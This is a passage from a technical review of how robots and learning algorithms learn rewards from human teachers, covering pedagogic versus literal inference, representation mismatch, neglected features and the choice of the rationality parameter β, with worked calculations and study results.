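- **H₁**, the pedagogic person, gets at least as good a result with R₀ as H₀ would.
- **R₁**, the pedagogic robot, responds as well as possible to H₁.

U(H, R) is the payoff that a person and a robot share, which could be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's conclusions. Milli and Dragan prove that in every game of this kind

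U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best possible response to H₁, so R₀ cannot do better with H₁ than R₁ does.
2. H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best possible response to H₀, so R₁ cannot do better with H₀ than R₀ does.

The proof doesn't require the person, H₁, to be rational. H₁ can be a clumsy teacher, as long as trying to teach doesn't make a literal robot perform worse.

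The pavement example shows how the four pairs differ. Here the payoff is 1 minus the squared error of the robot's belief, where the correct belief is 1 if grass is allowed and 0 if it is not. The pedagogic person always uses allowed grass. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot's belief is 1/3 and the pedagogic robot's is 0. After a walk on the grass, both robots' beliefs are 1.

| Person and robot | Payoff if grass is allowed | Payoff if grass is forbidden | Average |
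|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person, pedagogic robot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedagogic person, literal robot | 1 | 8/9 | 0.944 |
| Literal person, literal robot | 7/9 | 8/9 | 0.833 |
| Literal person, pedagogic robot | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The literal robot stays too unsure when it learns from a pedagogic person. The pedagogic robot makes a more serious mistake with a literal person. When grass is allowed, half of the time it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, and nothing it sees later can correct this because a probability of zero stays at zero under Bayes' rule.

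The theorem alone doesn't justify building the literal robot, because it compares only the two mismatched pairs. The designer also needs to know how common each kind of person is. In this example, the pedagogic robot does 0.056 better than the literal robot with a pedagogic person and 0.083 worse with a literal one, so it is the better choice if more than 60% of people are pedagogic. The break-even point will differ in other tasks.

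### Testing the robots on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested this on the demonstrations that 60 people had given in Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. From each demonstration, a literal robot and a pedagogic robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was correct.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though this difference was not significant.

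The theorem assumes that R₁ is the best response to the pedagogic person, which is true only if the robot's model of that person is right. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model, even though it came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to make it behave like them.

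Some of the people who were asked to teach may not have done so. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and 30% did not, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

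This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these affect the literal robot less. The data come from one simple grid task, so they don't show that the result holds for teaching in general.

#### Why a better model of people may not help

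Milli and Dragan tried to improve the robot's model of its teacher by using a mixture, in which the person takes each step pedagogically with some probability and literally otherwise. The mixture predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either pure model, even when one of the two made up only 1% of it. But a robot that used the mixture to infer the reward did no better than before.

Prediction and inference are different tasks. Prediction asks how probable the behaviour is given the goal, while inference asks how probable the goal is given the behaviour. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that a model can be better at one and worse at the other. Suppose people with two equally probable goals produce three kinds of demonstration, A, B and C. The data contain nine demonstrations:

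| Goal | Demonstrations in the data | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, B | A 2/3, B 1/3 | A 2/3, B 1/3 |
| 2 | B, B, C, C, C, C | B 1/3, C 2/3 | B 2/3, C 1/3 |

Model 1 describes people with goal 2 perfectly, while Model 2 describes the opposite of their habits. The product of the probabilities for the nine demonstrations is four times as high under Model 1 as under Model 2.

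Now the robot has to infer the goal. In both models, A can come only from goal 1 and C only from goal 2, so only the three Bs are ambiguous. In model 1, B is equally probable under both goals, so the correct goal gets a probability of 1/2 each time, or 1/8 for all three. In model 2, goal 2 has a probability of 2/3 after B. Goal 2 is correct for two of the Bs and goal 1 for the other, so the three correct goals together get a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27. This is slightly higher than 1/8, even though model 2 is worse at predicting what people do.

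A designer could instead optimise the model directly for inferring goals, but Milli and Dragan note that this is a harder problem. They also suggest making robots that are easier for people to teach. A simpler robot might be better if people can predict what it will learn.

### Working out how each person teaches

A robot doesn't have to make the same assumption about everyone. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could infer each teacher's α from the data. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, develop a general method for this. The robot gives a probability to every combination of target and teaching strategy, and updates them together:

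new P(target, strategy) ∝ old P(target, strategy) × P(action | target, strategy)

In the pavement example, suppose the robot considers a literal and a pedagogic person equally probable. After the person walks on the pavement, the robot assigns a probability of 1/5 to the grass being allowed, compared with 1/3 for the literal robot and 0 for the pedagogic robot. Suppose it then reads a sign saying that the grass was allowed. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass, so the robot concludes that this person is literal. If the same person walks on the pavement again at the next lawn, the robot assigns a probability of 1/3 to that grass being allowed. The pedagogic robot could not have learned from the sign, because it had already assigned a probability of 0 to the grass being allowed.

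Losey and O'Malley give the example of a robot that learns to sort screws into short and long ones. A person points to one short screw, chosen either at random or because it is close to the longest that counts as short. Averaged over 100,000 simulated people, a robot that inferred how the person chose the screw sorted more screws correctly than robots that always assumed one strategy. Even when 90% of people pointed to a screw near the boundary and the robot initially expected only half to do so, it eventually performed about as well as a robot that knew each person's strategy.

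They then simulated demonstrations in grids with 4, 8 or 16 features, with 100 people in each condition. They represented each person's strategy as a number from −1 to +1. People at the lower end favoured places with low rewards, those at the upper end favoured places with high rewards, and those at zero followed the ordinary Boltzmann-rational model. The robot that inferred this number lost less reward than robots that assumed −1 or +1, even when some of the people's actions were completely random.

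This comparison may make the method look better than it is. The fixed robots assumed the two most extreme strategies. Losey and O'Malley did not include a robot that assumed zero, which is the standard choice and would have been closer to most of the simulated people.

The method also assumes that each person keeps to one strategy and that the strategy is among those the robot considers. Random actions violate the second assumption only mildly. These simulations involved no people, and their results may not hold for real teachers. Milli and Dragan's mixture of strategies helped to predict real teachers but not to learn from them.

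### When the teacher's picture of the learner is out of date

A person who is trying to teach can still teach the wrong thing, because they choose data based on their picture of the learner. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, study what happens when that picture is out of date, which they call teacher-model drift. In their example, several members of a family teach a household robot to set the table. One teaches it where the cutlery goes, and another later corrects the position of the mug. The first person then comes back and teaches the mug's position again because they don't know that the robot has already learned it.

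The teachers in this work show the robot two arrangements and say which is better. As with the plums, a teacher who knows the answer can rule out more possibilities per comparison than a robot that asks its own questions. Such a robot gains at most one bit per comparison on average, enough to halve the possibilities.

Drift reduces this advantage, and Mirenzi and Admoni measure it in bits too:

drift = log₂(possibilities the teacher thinks are left / possibilities actually left)

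Suppose a parent thinks the robot is still considering 64 arrangements, but someone else has already narrowed them to 16. The drift is log₂(64/16), or two bits. The parent picks a comparison that would rule out 48 of the 64, which is also worth two bits. If the robot has already ruled out those 48, it learns nothing.

The robot can prevent this by first showing the parent a comparison of its own, called an understanding statement, to reveal something it has learned. Mirenzi and Admoni propose that the robot choose the statement that most corrects the teacher's picture of what it knows, rather than one that summarises its average belief. To do this, the robot tracks what it thinks the teacher thinks it knows. Psychologists call this second-order theory of mind, or ToM-2.

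In simulations, four teachers took turns of two rounds each. The number of rounds the robot needed to get close to the true reward grew in proportion to the number of features:

| Who chose the comparisons | Rounds needed per feature |
|---|---|
| The robot | 1.6 |
| Teachers who always knew what the robot had learned | 0.8 |
| Teachers with outdated pictures | 1.1 |
| Teachers with outdated pictures who received ToM-2 statements | 0.95 |

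With 20 features, the robot takes 32 rounds if it asks questions, 16 with fully informed teachers, 22 with drift and 19 with ToM-2 statements. Summaries of the robot's average belief helped with ten features but not with 20 or more.

Mirenzi and Admoni also tested the idea with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot's final belief was closer to the true reward with ToM-2 statements than with no statements or with summaries. The improvements were small, at 0.30 standard deviations of the difference between conditions compared with no statements, and 0.24 compared with summaries. In the rounds taught by people, ToM-2 statements helped significantly more than no statements, but not significantly more than summaries.

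The method assumes that people update their beliefs about the robot exactly as the robot would and that they take in every statement. The simulated teachers were designed to do both, but people may not. The teacher and robot must also describe the table with the same features. The study included rounds in which the robot chose the comparisons, but the paper does not analyse them, so the evidence for letting the teacher choose comes from the theory and the simulations.

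## What happens when teacher and learner see the task through different features?

Mirenzi and Admoni's robot and its teachers describe a table setting with the same features. In practice, a person and a machine often represent a task differently. The machine may lack a feature that the person cares about. The two may have the same features but disagree about which situations are alike. Or the person may rely on cues while teaching that the machine never observes. These representation mismatches differ from a person neglecting a feature that both know, which Merker and colleagues study, and from a person having wrong beliefs about how a robot learns.

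### When the learner lacks a feature

Many algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning look for a policy with the same feature totals as the demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, such a policy earns the same reward as the teacher, whatever the weights are. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) examines what happens to this guarantee when the learner cannot see all the features.

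Suppose that a person who carries coffee across a table has the reward

reward = 0.6 × (steadiness of the cup) + 0.8 × (distance from the laptop)

and gives a demonstration that scores 5 on both features, for a reward of 7. A robot that measures only steadiness can match the 5 it sees and still carry the cup right over the laptop. Its totals are then 5 and 0, and its reward is 3. More demonstrations won't help, because the robot already copies everything it can see.

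Haug and colleagues call their measure of this danger the teaching risk. Let w be the true weights, scaled so that their squares add up to one, and let v be any change in the features that makes no difference to what the learner observes. Then

teaching risk = the largest value of w · v, over all such changes v of length 1 or less

A learner that matches everything it sees can differ from the teacher only by an invisible change of this kind. The difference in their rewards is w times that change, so

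difference in reward ≤ teaching risk × length of the difference in feature totals

For the robot that measures only steadiness, the invisible direction is distance from the laptop. The teaching risk is 0.8, the totals differ by 5, and the robot loses 0.8 × 5 = 4. Other sensors would give other results:

| What the robot measures | Teaching risk | Totals that look the same as the demonstration | True reward |
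|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0 | 5 and 5 | 7 |
| Only their sum | 0.14 | 10 and 0 | 6 |
| Only distance from the laptop | 0.6 | 0 and 5 | 4 |
| Only steadiness | 0.8 | 5 and 0 | 3 |

A robot that measures only the sum has a single number to learn from, like the robots in the last two rows, but its risk is much lower. The person values the two features almost equally, so they lose little when one is exchanged for the other.

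Demonstrating the best policy is not always the best way to teach such a learner. Haug and colleagues describe five cells in a row with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, up to a scaling factor. The agent has to move at every step, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. As far as the learner can tell, doing the same at the left-hand end matches this demonstration perfectly, but it earns −0.75. If the teacher instead moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, the learner will earn either 0.25 or −0.25. This makes the worst outcome less bad but doesn't show the learner which way to go. If it is equally likely to go either way, its expected reward is zero after either demonstration.

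The better remedy is to give the learner more features. This could mean installing a sensor on a robot or pointing out something a human learner had overlooked. Haug and colleagues' algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most, lets the learner train on demonstrations, and repeats. A coffee robot that started with neither feature would have a teaching risk of 1. The algorithm would add distance from the laptop first, because that would lower the risk to 0.6, compared with 0.8 for steadiness.

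In simulated grids with 100 features, learners did consistently better with this method than with randomly chosen features. They did almost as well as with a much slower method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature. Teaching risk only sets an upper limit on how much a learner can lose, and learners often performed well even when it was high. This happened especially when future rewards kept most of their value, because learners then only needed to know where one good place was.

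The algorithm requires a teacher who knows the true weights and exactly what the learner can observe, and few people teaching a household robot would know either. But Haug and colleagues prove that, under a technical assumption, when the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's best behaviour looks like a mistake to the learner, whatever weights it tries. The person with the coffee gives up a little steadiness to go round the laptop, and a robot that measures only steadiness cannot detect the benefit of avoiding the laptop. A learner could treat such apparent mistakes as a sign that it lacks a feature.

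### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built a robot that looks for this warning in people's corrections. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm to keep it away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm a little closer to the table. The usual update, written here for rewards, is

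new weight = old weight + α × (change in the feature)

where α sets the size of the step. The robot therefore learns to carry things close to the table, which the person never asked for.

But a person who wanted the arm closer to the table would have pushed straight down. Bobu and colleagues' robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

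estimated β = k / [2 × (strength of actual push² − strength of smallest push²)]

where k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, and the person pushes with a strength of 4 sideways and 3 downwards. The squared strength is 16 + 9 = 25, while a push of 3 straight down would have had the same effect on the distance to the table. The estimate is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the person had pushed only 0.5 sideways, it would have been 4.

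β is the consistency parameter from the Boltzmann-rational model. A designer would normally read a low β as a sign of a careless person. Bobu and colleagues read it as a sign of hypothesis-space misspecification, meaning that what the person wants is not among the goals the robot can represent. From recorded pushes whose purpose they knew, they worked out how likely each value of β is when the robot has the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses this to calculate the probability p that a push concerns something it knows about, and reduces its update accordingly:

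new weight = old weight + α × p × (change in the feature)

Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm carrying a cup. In two tasks the arm held the cup too high above the table, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot had the feature that people needed to correct, and in the other it lacked that feature. Each person corrected both a robot using the method and one that fully trusted every push, without knowing how either worked.

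The new method brought the robot's movements significantly closer to the desired ones when the robot lacked the feature. It made no significant difference when the robot had the feature, so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections. They did not report that the robot understood or completed the task better, understandably, since the method only prevents the robot from learning something wrong and cannot supply the missing feature.

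#### When the wrong explanation fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations. The robot now assigns a probability to every combination of feature weights and β. A set of weights that explains the demonstration well receives a high β, and if no set does, β is low for all of them.

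Twelve people guided the robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right goal. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, and when people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, it correctly had little confidence in any goal.

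But the method failed when the demonstrations of protecting the body began from a different position. Some of these movements also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from one of them the robot inferred with confidence that the laptop mattered. Combining all 12 demonstrations reduced its confidence, because some people had ignored the laptop, but the robot still slightly favoured avoiding the laptop as the explanation.

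Bobu (2020) considers this the method's greatest drawback in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*. Giving the robot more features can even make the problem harder to detect, because with more hypotheses it is more likely to have a wrong one that fits. Varied demonstrations help because a single wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain them all.

Later methods let people supply the missing feature. One is Feature Expansive Reward Learning, which *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes and extends. A person guides the robot along a few short paths from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop to a spot far from it. A neural network then learns a quantity that falls steadily along each path. In the extension, the person can move an object instead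 of the robot. If someone moves the laptop while the robot's path stays the same, only the laptop can explain the difference. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* points to recent work that lets users edit the robot's set of features directly.

### When they disagree about what is similar

A robot can have trouble identifying a teacher's goal even when it has a feature for that goal. In another of Bobu and colleagues' tests, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature for this added up the distance to the table over the whole movement, so the best movement by this measure dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them. The robot could not clearly identify their goal from a single demonstration and needed all 12.

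Examples can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a robot has to sort a wine glass, a china cup, a steel mug and an iron pan into fragile and sturdy objects. The teacher labels the glass "fragile" and the pan "sturdy" and expects the robot to give each remaining object the label of the more similar example. If the robot compares materials, it will label both correctly. But suppose it compares heights instead, and the glass is 20 cm tall, the mug 14, the cup 8 and the pan 5. It will then label the mug fragile and the cup sturdy, although both of the teacher's labels were correct.

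Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, designed a setting called GRADE to study such disagreements separately from the teacher's knowledge. Teacher and student each see the same items on their own grid, where neighbouring items count as similar, but some items have swapped places on one of the grids. Representational alignment is high when there are few swaps and the items haven't moved far. The teacher reveals one labelled item from the centre of each category on the teacher's own grid. The simulated student then gives every other item the label of the nearest revealed one. The researchers can also give the teacher some wrong labels.

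Students sometimes learned more from a teacher who made mistakes but shared their view of the grid than from an accurate teacher who saw it differently. This could happen with the four objects if the teacher and the robot both compare materials, but the teacher wrongly labels the pan "fragile". The robot will then call everything fragile, so it gets the cup right and the mug wrong. The robot that compared heights got neither right, even though its teacher was accurate.

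Sucholutsky and colleagues then had machine teachers teach 480 people. They saw either a grid of blank cells, where only position mattered, or a grid of stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by their body proportions. Each category filled either a quarter of the grid or a column. Higher alignment generally led to more correct answers. People taught by a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 were about as accurate as those taught by one with an error rate of 40% and an alignment of 0.8.

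This comparison is less direct than it sounds, because every participant had a teacher who made no errors. The researchers simulated errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers and re-marking people's responses, so they could not observe how people respond to odd-looking labels from a teacher. The benefit of alignment was also less clear when the categories were columns. With blank cells, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was 0.59, which was not significant. Several people seemed to expect another pattern, such as a tiling, and did not simply copy the nearest label.

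#### One teacher and many students

A teacher who knows how a student sees the grid can choose examples for that student. Teaching a whole class is harder because one set of examples has to suit everyone. In simulations, the teacher tried 100 random sets and kept the one with the best average result. Accuracy was high for a single student, fell quickly as the class grew, and then levelled off. Melo and Lopes similarly found that a single demonstration could mislead some members of a group.

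Assigning students to suitable teachers helped only a little. In simulated schools where groups of students had similar grids, average accuracy was 33% with random assignment and 37% when everyone had the teacher with the fewest errors. Choosing teachers by both errors and alignment raised it to 38%, and the best possible assignment would have reached 43%.

All the teachers in GRADE were programs, and the learners were programs or people, so the experiments do not show how a person would teach a misaligned machine. The lessons also had only one round, whereas a person who saw the robot call a steel mug fragile could respond with another example or explain that the material is what matters.

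### When the teacher sees what the learner can't

In the *RAIL* experiments (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026), the teacher has information that the student never gets. In one task, an agent starts at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 60 steps to reach a target in one of the corners. The teacher, a trained policy, can see which corner the target is in and goes straight there. The student cannot see the target, so the demonstrations seem to contradict each other, with the teacher leaving the same starting point in four different directions. A student that copied these demonstrations reached the target 24% of the time, about as often as if it had picked a corner at random.

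The student could have solved this task by searching all four corners, which takes only 28 steps. A student that learned by trial and error always succeeded. But the teacher never needs to search, so it never demonstrates a search to the student.

The difference between the teacher's performance and the student's is called the imitation gap. The gap can be zero if the teacher's actions depend only on things the student can also observe. But if two situations look identical to the student and the teacher acts differently in them, no number of demonstrations will enable the student to copy the teacher in both.

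Mammadov and colleagues used two other navigation tasks. In one, the agent crosses a field of obstacles. The teacher sees every neighbouring cell, while the student sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others. In the other, the agent collects five boxes in a room. The teacher knows where they all are, while the student has only a camera. The students' success rates were:

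| How the student learned | Corners | Obstacles | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's recorded actions | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| Copying the teacher's advice for situations the student got into (DAgger) | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Trial and error, with encouragement to agree with the teacher (COSIL) | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Copying a teacher that lost reward for actions that were hard to imitate (SITT) | 37% | 74% | 49% |
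| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Trial and error without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

The researchers then repeated the first four methods with students who had the same information as their teachers. All four succeeded every time in all three tasks. In the box task, this might be partly because the students now received coordinates, which are easier to use than camera images. A fourth task, in which a simulated robot has to run as fast as possible, avoids this problem because the student received images in both versions. A student that copied the teacher scored −268 when it could see only half of each image and 2,113 when it could see whole images, close to the teacher's 2,187.

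#### Changing the teacher to suit the student

RAIL stands for Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning. It prevents the teacher from relying on private information in the first place:

1. The teacher acts, and the system records what both teacher and student would observe at each moment.
2. Two neural networks translate these observations into a common code. Their training makes the two codes for the same moment match and keeps the codes for different moments distinct.
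3. The teacher learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, using only this code.
4. These steps repeat until training ends. The student then uses the teacher's policy with codes from its own observations.

Training the teacher to maximize reward must not change the code. When Mammadov and colleagues allowed it to, private information leaked back into the code, and the student's success in the corner task fell from 100% to 28%. With the normal method, a separate network using the teacher's code identified the target corner only 25.4% of the time, almost exactly chance, though it identified the agent's own position perfectly. Because the code left out the target's location, the teacher had to learn a strategy that the student could also use.

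Designers can do this to an algorithmic teacher because they control what it observes and can retrain it from scratch. Each training run in these experiments took between one and seven hours on one computer. A person who knows where the laptop is cannot forget it to demonstrate how to search, and will not practise a task for a million steps. But designers can change what a person sees while teaching.

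#### Changing what a human teacher sees

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, tried this with 18 novices who used their hand movements to make a simulated robot hand put a mug into a box. Six saw the robot hand itself. Another six saw only 11 points at its fingertips and joints, all in colour. The last six saw the same 11 points, but only the five on the thumb and index finger were in colour. Coloured points brightened near the mug. Each novice made 100 attempts, as did each of four experts who saw the robot hand itself.

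The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on these demonstrations. One received a point cloud, a set of points in space from a depth camera that always showed the real hand, along with the positions of the robot's joints. The other received only the 11 points on the hand and two on the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy put the mug in the box within 400 steps:

| What the operators saw | Successful demonstrations | Point-cloud policy | Keypoint policy |
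|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All points in colour | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Only thumb and index finger in colour | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real hand (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Colouring only the thumb and index finger produced the most successful demonstrations among the novices. The novices in this condition also reported the lowest workload and moved most consistently on four of five measures. Yet their demonstrations gave the point-cloud policy its worst result and the keypoint policy its best from novice data. Every policy trained on 100 demonstrations, so these results reflect the quality of the demonstrations, not their number.

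The results don't fully support the idea that demonstrations work best when the operator and the policy see the same points. The novices who saw all the points in colour saw the same points as the keypoint policy, but their demonstrations were no more useful to it than to the point-cloud policy. Those who saw the real hand did not see the keypoint policy's points, and their demonstrations still led to a gain of almost nine percentage points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the operator's display and the policy's observations together, and that a shared representation helps only if it is well designed.

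The evidence for the change in ranking is limited. Switching to the keypoint policy helped the thumb-and-index demonstrations in all five training runs, but their lead over the real-hand group's demonstrations shrank from at least 14 points at 200 steps to one point at 400, and had disappeared by 600. The two policies also used different network architectures. Each group had only six people, whose success rates varied widely, so one group may simply have included more skilful operators.

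## How do limits of attention, knowledge and consistency in the teacher affect what is learned?

A person can use the same features as the learner and still teach some of them badly. Someone who concentrates on keeping a full cup upright may not notice how close it comes to a laptop. People also misjudge how objects move and sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. A learner that assumes all of this teaching is accurate will learn the person's mistakes as well as the goal.

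### Not caring and not paying attention

Even with a separate β for each feature, demonstrations can't show whether a person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it, so the robot has to ask. The method that Merker and colleagues propose, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), has three steps:

1. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Features that people control carefully vary little.
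2. It names the features that vary suspiciously and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.
3. It learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but trusts each set mainly for the features the person was attending to.

The first step needs a standard of comparison. Suppose five demonstrations pass the laptop at distances of 10, 25, 35, 45 and 60 cm, which gives a variance of 362.5 cm². To judge whether this is high, Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who pursue different combinations of features, and record how much each feature varies when a demonstrator pursues it and when they don't. If a variance this large is eight times as common among demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who don't, and the robot's initial probability of neglect was 20%, Bayes' rule raises it to 67%. The robot compares every possible set of neglected features this way,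 16 sets for four features and 256 for eight.

An irrelevant feature varies just as much as a neglected one, so a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the cup's distance from an apple. This saves the person from pointless questions, but the robot will never ask about the apple, even if this person cares about it.

The question follows a fixed template, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". When the robot learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the laptop and a low one for everything else. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse. Without this reweighting, ten careless demonstrations could outweigh three careful ones and suggest that the laptop hardly matters. If people tilt the cup a little while concentrating on the laptop, the robot might also conclude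 that they don't mind spills.

In simulations, a robot arm began with ten demonstrations in which the demonstrator neglected one or two features, and then requested up to five more. A robot using ASQ generally recovered the reward better than one that asked about random features, and nearly as well as one that was told which features the demonstrator had neglected. Neglecting the cup's height above the table did little harm. The robot's learned reward was already good before it requested more demonstrations, because movements that did well on the other features also tended to stay low.

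Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. They all knew that the cup should stay upright, low, and away from the laptop and from people. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot provided no guidance, performed the task as it currently understood it, or named the neglected feature. The change in the quality of its behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test movements, was:

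| What the robot did before the new demonstrations | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Only the last row includes the reweighting. Without it, naming the feature led to a change of −0.017, about the same as the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the reweighting to all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. The benefit therefore came largely from the robot's knowledge of what people were attending to, rather than from better demonstrations alone. A robot can reasonably assume it has this knowledge only if it has told people what to attend to. People who had watched the robot perform the task often misidentified the feature it was neglecting.

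Naming the feature did not reduce people's workload. Five of the 12 participants preferred having the feature named, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature, so this study did not test whether it could find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

### Asking for comparisons instead

ASQ has people demonstrate what they found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot does more of the work by generating two movements, and the person only has to choose the better one.

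A standard learner would start from its estimate of the reward after the demonstrations and choose questions that reduce its uncertainty most. If the demonstrations were careless about distance from people, this estimate might be confidently wrong, and the first few answers would only undo the error. The new method corrects the starting point:

- For features that the person taught well, the robot keeps its estimate.
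- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and treats all weights as equally probable.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing questions automatically selects movements that differ in them. In simulations, this robot's behaviour scored 13.0% higher than the standard learner's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. But if the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it threw away useful information and had to relearn it.

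The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on when comparing the movements. In a study, 12 people each answered ten questions per task on a screen. The corrected starting point and this explanation each led to significantly better rewards, and they helped even more together. With the explanation, people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. Again, the robot had the correct list of neglected features.

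But focusing on one feature for too long can make the robot perform worse. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for distance from people and 0.8 for keeping the cup upright, and the robot requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If every answer concerns only distance, the weight for distance may grow to 0.9. The weight for keeping the cup upright can then be no more than √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, and the robot will accept spills to stay further away. This happened in the simulations with a single neglected feature, where explanations helped at first but performance later declined. One participant also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature over the others.

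Merker and colleagues also compared the workload ratings with those from the ASQ study, which had different participants. Average physical demand was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. The difference in overall workload was not significant, so comparisons took less physical effort but may not have been mentally easier.

#### Asking for the reason

A person's choice between two movements also doesn't show which feature they based it on. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a preference for red explains every answer as well as a preference for large boxes does. The robot may then choose a small red box over a large blue one.

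ReCouPLe adds a short reason to each choice a person makes between movements, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the robot represents movements. The robot splits the reward of each movement into a part along this direction and a remainder, and training makes the first part account for the person's choice. The robot then no longer rewards the colour of a box when the person chose by size. When colours and sizes no longer went together, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as with methods that didn't use reasons in this way.

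### Overestimating and underestimating β

Merker and colleagues' robot chooses its β values based on an estimate of what people attended to. More often, designers set a single β for all features without measuring it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. A person chooses ten times between a wide route around the laptop and a short one past it, and takes the wide route nine times. The robot considers two equally probable hypotheses. Either the person is careful, so that the wide route is worth 1 more than the short one, or the person is indifferent. For a careful person, the choices have a probability proportional to p⁹ × (1 − p), where p = e^β / (e^β + 1), while an indifferent person takes each route half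 the time. The robot concludes:

| β that the robot assumes | Chance that a careful person takes the wide route | Robot's belief that the person is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 84% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 4% |

The person's actual consistency corresponds to a β of 2.2. A robot that assumes 0.5 reaches the right conclusion, but with less confidence. A robot that assumes 10 expects a careful person to almost never take the short route, so it concludes from a single lapse that the person doesn't care about the laptop at all.

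Ghosal and colleagues prove that this asymmetry is general. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among the best explanations of their choices, whatever β the robot assumes. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend that designers who can't measure β underestimate it.

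In a calibration phase, simulated people pursued four rewards that the robot already knew and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The robot estimated β by choosing the value that made this feedback most probable, then learned a new reward from five more pieces of feedback. It did almost as well as a robot that knew the true β. When people were very inconsistent, it did much better than a robot that assumed a β of 1.

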